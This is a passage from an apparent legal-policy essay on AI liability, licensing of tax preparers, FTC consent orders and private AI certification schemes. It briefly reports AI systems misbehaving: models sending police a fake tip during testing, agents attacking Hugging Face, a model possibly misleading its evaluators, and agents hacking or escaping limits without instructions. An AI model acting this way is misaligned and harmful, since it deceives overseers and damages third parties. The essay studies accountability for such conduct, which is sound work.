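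An accountant who relies on an AI will probably bear most of the responsibility, as Alarie, McCreight and Tucciarone (2023) argued in an article on AI-generated tax advice. They work for Blue J Legal, which sells AI tax research tools, so the conclusion suits their employer, but the IRS's 2026 alert to practitioners rests on the same view. People who use an AI without an accountant have less protection. They owe any tax they underpaid and perhaps a 20 percent penalty. Alarie and colleagues suggested that courts might one day excuse a taxpayer who relied on a widely trusted AI, but the Tax Court was unsympathetic to a similar defense in 2000, observing that tax software is only as good as the information its user enters.

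### Hypothetical: what careless returns pay

All the figures below are invented except the penalty amounts.

A hypothetical tax preparer completes 300 returns a season at $250 each. Skipping the questions about income and family saves $40 worth of time per return, or $12,000 a season, but causes 150 of the returns to understate the tax. The IRS might plausibly penalize one in 500 of these, because it audits well under 1 percent of individual returns and penalizes preparers in few of those audits.

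A hypothetical AI tax service has a million users who pay $50 each. Its maker saves $3 million by not testing it on the new year's tax rules, and it makes the same mistake on 50,000 returns.

| | Human preparer | AI service, errors found one at a time | AI service, IRS traces the shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by carelessness | $12,000 | $3 million | $3 million |
| Returns penalized | 0.3 on average | 100 on average | 50,000 |
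| Total at $1,000 each | $300 | $100,000 | $50 million |
| Total at $5,000 each | $1,500 | $500,000 | $250 million |

Carelessness is profitable for the human preparer even if the IRS proves recklessness in every case it brings. The preparer would lose money only if the IRS penalized more than 8 percent of the bad returns at $1,000 each.

The AI company keeps nearly all of its $3 million if IRS auditors treat each return as an isolated error. If they trace the errors to the product and penalize all of them, a 6 percent chance of discovery is enough to make skipping the tests unprofitable on average. The $1,000 minimum penalty, which Congress wrote with human preparers in mind, is 20 times what this company charges.

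Electronically filed returns carry a code that identifies the software, so the IRS can group them by product. It cannot identify the returns of customers who take advice from a chatbot and type the figures into another company's product. The IRS also has only three years after a return is filed to impose the smaller penalty, and the company would contest a $50 million bill. The IRS might collect a larger share than it has from human preparers, who had paid less than a fifth of one recent batch of penalties, but only if the company had the money.

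### Orders that close a business

The government can also ask a federal judge for an injunction under section 7407, which lets courts ban repeat offenders. The trial judge in *Loving* cited that provision against the IRS. Grounds for an injunction include guaranteeing a refund, lying about one's credentials, and conduct that section 6694 penalizes.

Such an order can end a large business. In 2012 the Justice Department sued the company behind Instant Tax Service, which it described as the fourth-largest tax preparation firm in the country. After a trial, a federal judge in Ohio shut the company down in November 2013. By then it had operated through another filing season. A licensing requirement would have let the IRS refuse the firm at the start, although an exam on tax law would not have revealed that it planned to cheat.

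The injunction power should apply to an AI company that counts as a preparer. A judge could order the company to stop a practice, such as claiming a credit without asking who lives in the home, and the order would still apply if the company replaced its model.

### The FTC's orders as licenses for one firm

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its broad power over unfair and deceptive practices against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do.

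DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 and agreed not to advertise its service as equivalent to a professional unless it had evidence, but it could keep selling the service. An FTC settlement like this, called a consent order, typically lasts twenty years, and each violation can cost the company more than $50,000.

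The order resembles product approval because DoNotPay needs proof before it makes a claim, but the FTC does not check that proof in advance. The company decides for itself whether its evidence is good enough and pays if it was wrong.

The FTC's 2023 settlement with the drugstore chain Rite Aid came closer to a license. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system had flagged innocent customers. The order banned the chain from using the technology for security for five years. If it resumes after that, it must test the system's accuracy, monitor it for harm, and shut it down if it cannot control the risks. Rite Aid must follow these terms because it agreed to them. No federal statute imposes them on stores in general, so its competitors remain free to use the same product.

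An agency can often get more through a settlement than it could win in court. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory that had refused to settle, to adopt a "reasonable" data security program. The court found the order too vague to enforce. A company that settles gives up that objection, and it may accept twenty years of conditions to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, even one it would have won.

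Consent orders also last only as long as the FTC supports them. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, a maker of AI writing tools, from offering a feature that generated customer reviews. It had no evidence that Rytr itself had published a fake review, and two of the five commissioners dissented. A year later, with different members, the FTC set the order aside, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

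The other limit is how much money the FTC can make companies pay. In most cases it cannot fine a company for its first deceptive or unfair act, and since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling it has found it harder to get refunds for customers. A company that expects a mild first order may exaggerate its claims until the FTC notices.

### Whether the major questions doctrine limits enforcement

If an agency cannot license AI companies by rule, it might try to reach the same result one lawsuit at a time. Under the major questions doctrine, courts demand clear authorization for very large powers. Scholars disagree about whether the doctrine also applies to enforcement.

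In *Agency Enforcement Proceedings and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), Louis Capozzi, the solicitor general of Missouri, argues that it does. He relies mainly on the Securities and Exchange Commission's campaign against cryptocurrency companies. In 2021 its chairman, Gary Gensler, testified that "only Congress could really address" crypto exchanges. The agency later sued crypto companies under the securities laws of the 1930s. Capozzi objects that the lawsuits changed the law for an entire industry without public comment, and that the change was retroactive because they punished conduct the agency had tolerated at the time.

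He is responding to Todd Phillips and Beau Baumann, who argued in 2024 that the doctrine should cover only rules. They consider enforcement cases less "major" because each one binds a single defendant under a judge's supervision, while a rule binds everyone in an industry. They add that private parties may bring some of the same suits, in which no agency claims any power.

Capozzi answers that courts consider how much power an agency's legal theory would give it, not only the case before them. *West Virginia v. EPA* supports him, since the Supreme Court considered what the EPA could do next if its reading were right. He also cites three enforcement cases. In 1897 the Court refused to enforce a railroad rate set by the Interstate Commerce Commission. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958) it held that the State Department could not deny a passport to a suspected Communist. In 2023 a federal appeals court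 relied partly on the major questions doctrine in rejecting the National Labor Relations Board's ruling against Tesla's uniform policy.

The railroad case helps him less than it appears to. The Court called judging whether past rates were reasonable a judicial act and setting future rates a legislative one. The commission lost because it had set future rates. That distinction fits Phillips and Baumann's line between enforcement and lawmaking fairly well. *Kent* depended more on the freedom to travel than on economic importance. Tesla's case is the clearest precedent of the three, but it binds courts in only three states.

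Two federal trial judges in New York also refused to apply the doctrine to the SEC's crypto suits against Terraform Labs and Coinbase. The SEC dropped the Coinbase case in 2025 before an appeals court could rule.

For AI, the breadth of the agency's legal theory probably matters more than the form of the proceeding. The FTC needed no new reading of its statute to sue DoNotPay over advertising. But if it sued a developer on the theory that selling any powerful model without a government safety test is unfair, a win would in effect create a licensing rule, and Capozzi's argument would be strong. To meet the statute's test for unfairness, the agency would also have to show that the practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

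The dispute does not affect ordinary lawsuits by injured people, who enforce their own rights and claim no power from Congress.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

Product liability law holds sellers responsible for injuries from defective products. A plaintiff usually has to show that the design was unreasonably dangerous or that the seller gave no adequate warning. A seller of AI can first dispute whether software that produces words is a product.

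In the leading case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim go ahead. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats the decision as part of a trend toward applying product law to AI. But the judge held that the app was a product only for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

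Other families have sued OpenAI. In the best-known case, the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine claim that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, and OpenAI has responded that he broke its terms of use.

In December 2025 the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), written by lawyers for manufacturers, pointed out that no court had yet decided liability in the chatbot suits and argued that Congress should not build a statute on unproven claims. Ten months later, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents yet defined who pays for harm by AI agents or how careful developers must be. Settlements are part of the reason, because they compensate families without producing a ruling that later developers can follow.

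Existing law is weakest when an AI agent harms someone who never used it. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent breaks into a computer without instructions. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent did something that would be a crime if a human did it, Stanciuc reported. This may be too pessimistic about civil suits, since a victim could still sue the developer for negligence. But the victim would need evidence about the developer's testing, most of which the developer holds.

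On October 9, 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing, a new presidential task force warned companies to report such incidents at once and repair the harm. Eastland described the consequences for ignoring the warning as "unspecified". Such a warning cannot create a duty that no statute imposes.

### What Congress has proposed

The federal bills disagree about who should pay and what a victim should have to prove.

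The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems nationwide. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that individuals and state attorneys general could sue, and that a business using someone else's AI could usually leave the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's reach. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the business might have to pay in the developer's place, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. This would protect victims and give a hospital or bank a reason to avoid AI companies that could not pay a judgment.

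The bill also makes defects easier to prove. Under the text reproduced on congress.wiki, a jury could infer a defect without identifying it if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident. This matters for AI because even developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer.

Unlike the rest of the bill, one section would bar foreign developers from deploying AI in the United States until they name an American agent who can receive lawsuits, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. This is only a registration requirement, but the government could enforce it with a ban.

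Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect a developer from suits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or accountant, used the AI to serve a client. To keep the protection, the developer would have to publish the product's known limitations and avoid recklessness. The professional would then carry the risk alone, which makes very little sense unless they can check the AI's work.

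In October 2026, Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. Roll Call reported that Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

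A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by the developers' agents. Stanciuc reported that developers would be strictly liable, meaning they would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

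| Proposal | Who would pay | Would the victim have to prove carelessness? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer, or sometimes the business using the AI | Not always, but the product must be defective |
| RISE Act | The professional who used the AI, unless the developer loses its protection | Yes |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developer and operator | Yes, in the form of a failure to set reasonable limits |
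| CLAIM Act draft | Developer | No |

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and their sponsors, including Schiff with the MONITOR Act, will have to reintroduce them in January. Their prospects may improve then, since Democrats won both chambers in November and were preparing bills on AI testing and liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

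A new federal law could also weaken liability, because most injury law is state law. Stan reported that the Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models would also override state AI laws. If lawmakers wrote the override broadly, it could eliminate the claims that families are now bringing against chatbot companies.

### Where liability can replace a license

Liability requires no licensing statute and lets a company, such as a start-up with an AI tax product, enter the market without prior approval. Courts also judge what happened, while regulators writing a licensing exam have to predict which failures will matter. A lawsuit may work better than a license for mistakes that a customer notices, can trace to the seller and can put a price on.

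In other cases, the first obstacle is proving fault, which strict liability would not require. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), an article republished from The Conversation, argues that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies that expect to profit. It would also spare judges from deciding how much testing is enough, which few of them can do for a frontier model. But it would impose costs on useful products too. The company behind a medical AI that makes half as many mistakes as doctors would still have to pay for each one, while a careful doctor who makes a mistake may owe nothing.

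Contracts are another obstacle, because software companies commonly limit damages to about what the customer paid and send disputes to private arbitration. A user who loses $5,000 because of a $50 product may decide a lawsuit is not worth filing. The AI LEAD Act would restrict such terms. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from AI, would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to its business customers and bar the defense that an AI "acted on its own". Neither contract change would affect the owner of a hacked website, who never signed a contract.

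Victims can collect only what the defendant can pay. The small companies that a license would keep out are also the ones most likely to go bankrupt before their victims collect, which weakens part of the case for easy entry. Congress could require AI companies to carry insurance. But if a company could not sell without it, insurers would decide who may enter the market, and the requirement would start to work like a license.

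Some harms are too spread out for anyone to sue over. If an AI overstates refunds by $60 each on a million returns, the Treasury loses $60 million and no customer has reason to complain. Only an agency can pursue that loss, and it has to notice the pattern first.

Damages deter least effectively when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would make frontier developers strictly liable for disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon that their AI helped to create. The institute describes the possible damage as more than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". Damage on that scale is a good reason to worry about the risk, but also a reason to doubt that liability is an adequate remedy. A company worth $50 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $50 billion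 in damage or $5 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the worse outcome.

Weil proposes letting juries award extra damages in smaller cases where the same failure could have caused a catastrophe, so that the company pays for the risk while it still has money. This could work when smaller accidents come first, such as an agent escaping its limits and doing minor damage, but not when a disaster happens without one.

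## Private certification bodies

A private certifier can test a product before anyone uses it, whereas a lawsuit starts after someone has been hurt. Certification needs no act of Congress, because anyone may test a willing company's product and vouch for the result. According to Hatfield's *Professionally Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019), fire insurers paid for a study of building materials and electrical appliances after a series of fires in American cities, and Underwriters Laboratories (UL) grew out of that study. The laboratory opened in 1901, and by 1916 fees from manufacturers covered its costs. Insurers began to insist on UL-approved materials, and towns used its standards in their building codes.

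A seal like UL's rests on contract and trademark law. The certifier owns the mark and lets a company display it on certain conditions. If the company breaks those conditions, the certifier can withdraw the mark and sue over any continued use. Trademark law also bars the owner of a registered certification mark from selling the kind of product it certifies or refusing the mark to a product that meets the standard. A rejected company can petition to cancel the mark on either ground.

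### A seal for tax professionals' AI

Hatfield, a law professor at the University of Washington, worked out how a seal could cover AI for tax planning, or advising clients on how to arrange their affairs before taxable events occur. An accountant may rely on another expert's advice if the expert seems qualified and the advice doesn't look wrong. The accountant can check a human expert's education and reputation and ask them questions, but a program has no education to check, and the accountant may know too little to notice its mistakes.

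One proposal would have panels of CPAs and tax lawyers test AI tax-planning products for a fee. Any product marketed as generating customized plans to reduce tax could apply, so nobody would have to define AI. The panel would give the product simulated clients, and a supermajority would have to agree that it gives sound advice, identifies the most important facts, discloses its uncertainty, checks that the professional understands the plan, and keeps records of how the professional uses it.

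Hatfield wants practitioners on the panels because professional standards come from what competent practitioners do, which is why courts hear expert witnesses in malpractice cases. He doubts the professional associations could do the testing themselves. The American Bar Association's ethics committee had not updated its guidance on tax returns since 1985. The American Institute of CPAs knew the field better but had never graded commercial products, and it has no authority over lawyers.

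The IRS regulates both professions, and Hatfield considers its legal power over them "undeniable". But the agency is short of money, and it would be judging tools meant to reduce the taxes it collects. Hatfield compares this to letting police and prosecutors approve defense lawyers' software.

The IRS would only have to set qualifications for panel members, keep a registry of certified products, and excuse professionals from penalties if they had relied on a certified product in good faith. Certification would be voluntary, but accountants would prefer certified products because of the penalty protection, and developers would pay for the tests to win their business.

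This design has much stronger legal support than the license in *Loving* because a rule that treats reliance on a tested product as reasonable only explains how the IRS will apply the good-faith exception to its own penalty for preparers. Hatfield also wanted to amend Circular 230. The authority for that is weaker because a client who is planning a transaction has no dispute with the IRS yet. A 2004 law does preserve the Treasury's power to set standards for written advice on arrangements with potential for tax avoidance, which would cover some planning advice.

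The proposal would do little for people who ask a chatbot about their taxes without hiring a professional, because it relies on professionals' fear of penalties to lead to better products.

### Certifying the company that makes the AI

The most established AI certificate covers a company's procedures. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO, the international standards organization, published in 2023. The standard specifies an "AI management system", meaning the policies, assigned responsibilities and risk reviews a company uses to control its AI.

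ISO writes the standard but does not audit anyone. The company hires a certification body, which inspects its procedures and issues the certificate. An accreditation body checks the certifier. In the United States, ANAB does this through its *ISO/IEC 42001* program, using ISO/IEC 42006, a second standard that ISO (2025) published for certifiers.

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces the rules for certifiers, including those on conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI or carry out their internal audits, even if it calls the audit an "assessment". If a related firm has advised a company, the certifier should normally wait two years before certifying that company. The certifier must have insurance or an equivalent, in an amount that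 reflects its clients' revenue, and it alone decides whether to suspend or withdraw a certificate.

These rules stop a certifier from grading its own advice, but the company still chooses the certifier and pays it.

The certificate is also easy to misread. Auditors check whether a company has a process for finding errors and follows it, so a certified company can still sell an AI that gives wrong answers about the earned income tax credit. The certificate is useful to a hospital or bank buying AI, but it gives a customer little evidence that the answers are right.

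### Certificates for AI agents, tied to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) tests the product itself. Fortune (2025) described its goal as combining insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. The start-up announced $15 million in early funding from investors including Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic.

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements covering areas such as security, reliability and privacy. AIUC does the technical testing and issues the certificate, while an outside auditor collects evidence and writes the report (Schellman 2026). Schellman, an accounting firm, was the first such auditor, and BSI, the British certifier, now also audits companies' operational controls for the scheme. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, which partly solves the problem of a company replacing the model behind its service soon after passing.

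AIUC-1 certification makes a company eligible for insurance on what its AI agents do. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to obtain such a policy. Its certification tests included more than 5,000 simulated attacks. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, began letting certified companies add AIUC's mark to their entries in its public registry.

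The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. ISO's system divides most of those jobs among separate organizations. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a vendor decides which of its products to submit for certification. A buyer therefore has to check that the certificate covers the agent and model version being sold.

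AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if they certified a bad agent, because their insurance business would pay for the agent's mistakes. This is the best answer a private certifier can give, and fire insurers wanted UL to be strict for a similar reason. The strength of the answer depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. If a larger insurer backs the policies, AIUC could keep the fees and pass on most of the losses. An insurer also cares only about harm that leads to a claim, and inflated tax refunds seldom lead to one.

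### Certification in health care

Health care accreditors have begun to cover AI. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI and said a voluntary certification would follow. URAC, a smaller accreditor, opened an AI program that year with separate tracks for developers and for organizations that use the technology.

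The Joint Commission's guidance covers how a hospital chooses and monitors its AI, including software that the FDA does not review. This division of work seems sensible because the hospital can see how a tool performs on its own patients, which no test before the sale can show. But the hospital's certificate does not protect a patient who uses a health app at home.

### California's verifier law and its imitators

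Several states want to give private certifiers official status. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, calls them independent verification organizations. Under its plan, the government would decide what results it wants, and private experts would compete to test whether an AI achieves them.

Under the original proposal, a certified company would meet a heightened standard of care in an area such as children's safety, and the state would limit some of its liability in return, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) explained. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which includes the bill's successive drafts, shows that the first version would have let California's attorney general choose the certifiers. If a certified AI injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. Plaintiffs could have rebutted this presumption, and they ordinarily have to prove carelessness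 anyway. Still, a developer could have cited its official certification in response to every claim, and victims would have had to explain why experts had missed the defect.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains no presumption. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit of the AI is "relevant" but "not conclusive." Judges would probably have admitted that evidence without the law, so hiring a verifier brings almost no legal benefit. No one has to hire a verifier before selling AI in California.

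The law requires a state agency to publish criteria for verifiers by January 1, 2028. Verifiers may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but their fees may not depend on the result. The agency must also write a procedure for ending a verifier's designation that accounts for conflicts of interest, false statements and cybersecurity lapses. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, gives January 1 as the law's effective date, so California has no designated verifiers yet.

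A companion law, AB 1405, is stricter in one respect. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts AI audits in California that check compliance with state law must first register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Companies will still be allowed to sell AI without an audit.

California legislators had repeatedly added audit requirements to AI bills and then removed them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysis quotes business groups that objected to these requirements, partly because AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and had no professional standards. The committee concluded that the state first had to settle who could audit and under what rules. The California Chamber of Commerce then objected to a summer draft of SB 813 that would have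 had a seven-member commission write safety standards, saying that no seven people could know enough about every industry. The final law does not include the commission.

Other states have moved more cautiously. According to Fathom (2026), Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April 2026, and Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot program. An Ohio bill would require the verifiers to hold a state license (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). Illinois went furthest of these states by making audits of large developers compulsory from 2028.

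Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have a federal center license verifiers and require large frontier developers to hire one twice a year. The verifier would check compliance, and the center could refer violations to the attorney general. According to the committee, however, developers would not need a passing result before releasing a model.

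### Hypothetical: a certifier that fails its clients

All the figures in this example are invented. A certifier has 100 clients that each pay $50,000 a year. Each audit costs it $30,000, so it makes $20,000 per client, or $2 million in total. Twenty of the clients sell AI products that don't meet the standard.

If the certifier fails all twenty clients with bad products, five fix their products and stay, while fifteen move to a more lenient competitor. Ten clients that passed also leave because they worry about failing next year. If the certifier passes everyone, it keeps all 100 clients but risks a scandal that would cost it $2 million. Each bad product has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a public failure that people trace to the certifier, so the chance of at least one such failure in a given year is about 18 percent.

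| | Strict certifier | Lenient certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clients kept | 75 | 100 |
| Yearly profit before any scandal | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| Average yearly cost of scandals | None | About $360,000 |
| Average yearly profit | $1.5 million | About $1.64 million |

Leniency is more profitable than strictness, even though a scandal would cost a full year's profit. That would change only if a scandal cost more than about $2.7 million.

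California's ban on fees that depend on the result would not change these numbers, because every client in the example already pays $50,000 whether it passes or fails. The strict certifier loses money because its clients can switch to another certifier the following year.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues tested a better solution in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. In the experiment, some plants instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Auditors working under these rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

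But Gujarat's plants could not refuse to be audited, whereas a company in a voluntary program can leave if it dislikes the certifier it is assigned. The most effective known remedy for a private certifier's conflict of interest therefore works best when the government makes the audit compulsory, which again raises the question of whether a federal agency has the statutory authority to do so.

Anthropic has proposed funding evaluators with government money or a shared fund, so that they would not depend on any one developer. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, relied on OpenAI's help in 2026 to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 in computing credits for the inquiry. METR used one of OpenAI's models to read more than 70,000 messages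 between agents, and could not rule out that the model had misled it, because a version of that model had taken part in the attack. Few evaluators could have paid for that work themselves, though the free credits do not prove that METR went easy on OpenAI.

### The lesson of the credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Until the 1970s, investors paid for the ratings. The agencies then began to charge the borrowers, who could choose whichever agency gave them the best grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to huge numbers of securities built from risky home loans. The federal commission that investigated the crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

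The rating agencies had decades-old reputations, which should have made them careful, but government reliance on their ratings weakened that incentive. In 1975 the SEC began using ratings from officially recognized agencies to decide how much capital brokers had to hold, and other regulators used the same ratings to limit what banks, insurers and pension funds could buy. Investors then needed AAA ratings to satisfy a rule, whether or not they believed the ratings. The law professor Frank Partnoy called these ratings "regulatory licenses" because the agencies were selling market access more than information.

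Congress told regulators in 2010 to remove credit ratings from their rules. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over its ratings, but the same three agencies still dominate the business, and the borrowers they rate still pay them.

An AI seal could fail in the same way if a penalty defense or a government contract depends on it. Hatfield's plan offers some protection, because the IRS office that disciplines practitioners would see when certified products led to bad advice. It could look up how each panel member voted and disqualify those who approved a bad product. The SEC had no comparable way to check ratings before 2006, when Congress gave it direct power over the rating agencies.

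### The limits when government relies on a private body

UL, a private certifier, can refuse to certify a toaster without giving the manufacturer a hearing, because it has no public power. Constitutional questions arise when the government makes a private body's decision binding. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress and agencies may use private bodies to assist them but may not give them final authority over other people's rights.

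*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how much courts will let an agency rely on a private company. A private company runs the Federal Communications Commission's fund for phone and internet service and calculates how much money the fund needs. Its figures take effect unless the commission acts within 14 days. The challengers called this a rubber stamp, but the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement because the company only advises the commission, which keeps the power to decide.

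The D.C. Circuit was less tolerant in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). The law requires nearly all securities brokers to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body. FINRA tried to expel Alpine, a brokerage, through a fast procedure that would have put the expulsion into effect before the SEC could review it. The court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before SEC review, reasoning that expulsion would probably put the firm out of business first. It let FINRA's proceeding continue.

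Together, these cases suggest that a federal law could have private verifiers test AI models and recommend a result. But a developer would have a strong claim if a verifier's refusal kept its product off the market before a government official could review the refusal.

Antitrust law is the other limit, because the experts qualified to judge a product often compete with its maker. North Carolina's dental board consisted mostly of practicing dentists elected by other dentists. When beauticians and mall kiosks began whitening teeth at lower prices, the board ordered them to stop. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a state board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is exempt from federal antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

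Hatfield's panels would have a similar conflict, because CPAs and tax lawyers would be judging software that could take their clients. His requirement that the AI engage the professional may be good for clients, but it also guarantees that a professional stays involved. The IRS could reduce the risk by reviewing refusals itself and by including panel members who don't sell tax advice. California's law requires the agency to include engineers from competing AI companies in its working groups. The agency makes the final decision on the criteria, which is safer than letting those companies decide. The engineers could still favor tests that their own companies' products pass easily.

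Setting a purely private standard does not exempt a company from antitrust law either. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical pipe paid for 230 people to join a standards association and vote against plastic pipe, which was cheaper. Many states and towns copied the association's electrical code into law, so the vote kept plastic pipe out of much of the market. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt Allied Tube, one of the steel pipe makers, from antitrust liability.

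### When a seal becomes a license

A seal is a certification as long as a company without it may still do the work. How much depends on the seal can increase in stages.

| What depends on the seal | Example | Position of someone without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | AIUC's mark in an industry registry | Can be listed without the mark |
| Insurance | AIUC's policies | Must find other coverage or go without |
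| Evidence in court | Audits under SB 813 | Can offer other evidence of care |
| Relief from penalties | Hatfield's tax panels | Must prove that relying on the AI was reasonable |
| Government payment | Joint Commission accreditation for Medicare | Can ask for a state inspection instead |
| The right to do business | FINRA membership | Generally may not sell securities to the public |

Only the last row is a license in the strict sense. Joint Commission accreditation comes close, because few hospitals could survive without Medicare, but Congress also lets hospitals qualify through a state inspection. If Congress removed that option, the private accreditor would decide which hospitals stay open.

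A private certification requirement can have much the same effect as a government license, even without any law requiring it. If every malpractice insurer refused to cover accountants who used uncertified AI, the developer of an uncertified product would lose nearly all its professional customers. That developer could not invoke *Loving*, because no agency would have claimed any power. It could sue under antitrust law if the insurers had agreed to refuse coverage, but not if each had decided to do so independently.

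An agency that makes private certification compulsory needs the same statutory authority it would need to do the testing itself. After *Loving*, the IRS could not refuse a tax preparer an identification number for lacking a private body's certificate, just as it could not refuse one for failing the IRS's own exam.

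## What a licensing statute would have to say

Only Congress can give a federal agency the authority that the IRS lacked in *Loving*, and it has come close to doing so for tax preparers. The Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act would let the IRS refuse, suspend or revoke a preparer's tax identification number. Its drafters knew why the courts had rejected the IRS's earlier license, so the bill is a useful model for an AI licensing law.

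### The repair bill for tax preparers

Senators Mike Crapo and Ron Wyden, the Finance Committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat, introduced the bill as S. 3931 in February 2026. The committee approved it 26 to 1 on July 30, with Elizabeth Warren casting the only no vote, according to Roll Call's *IRS modernization bill approved by Senate panel* (2026). To save time, the Senate then put the text into H.R. 5349, a narrower bill the House had already passed, and approved the amended bill on September 30. House members had left Washington two weeks earlier, as Erb pointed out. In early December the bill was still waiting for a House vote, and it will die unless the House passes it before this Congress ends in January.

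The lopsided votes are weak evidence that Congress wants to license preparers, because most of the 65 changes do not concern them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised the changes to IRS appeals in its letter urging House members to pass the bill, *Support for H.R. 5349, the Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act* (2026), but did not mention preparers.

The drafters chose the tax code's section on preparers' numbers, which already covers everyone who prepares returns for pay, rather than extend section 330, which covers representatives. According to the Senate Finance Committee's description of the bill, present law has no process for denying or revoking a number and no list of grounds for doing so, and the bill would add both.

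Under the bill as introduced in Congress, a person could qualify for a number in any of three ways. Lawyers, CPAs and enrolled agents in good standing would qualify automatically. So would people with a state license whose requirements are comparable to the federal ones. Everyone else would have to pass a background check, be up to date on their own taxes and take up to 18 hours of classes a year.

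The IRS could revoke a number for incompetence, which the bill defines as a repeated pattern of errors that affected the tax owed. It could also revoke one for listed kinds of misconduct, such as a conviction for dishonesty or a tax debt left unpaid and undisputed for more than 180 days. The preparer would get notice and a chance for a hearing first. In urgent cases the agency could suspend a number for up to 180 days after a shorter process, but only to prevent serious harm to taxpayers or to tax administration. According to the Senate Finance Committee's summary, after two such suspensions in five years, the agency could not impose a third without deciding, through the ordinary process, to suspend or revoke the number.

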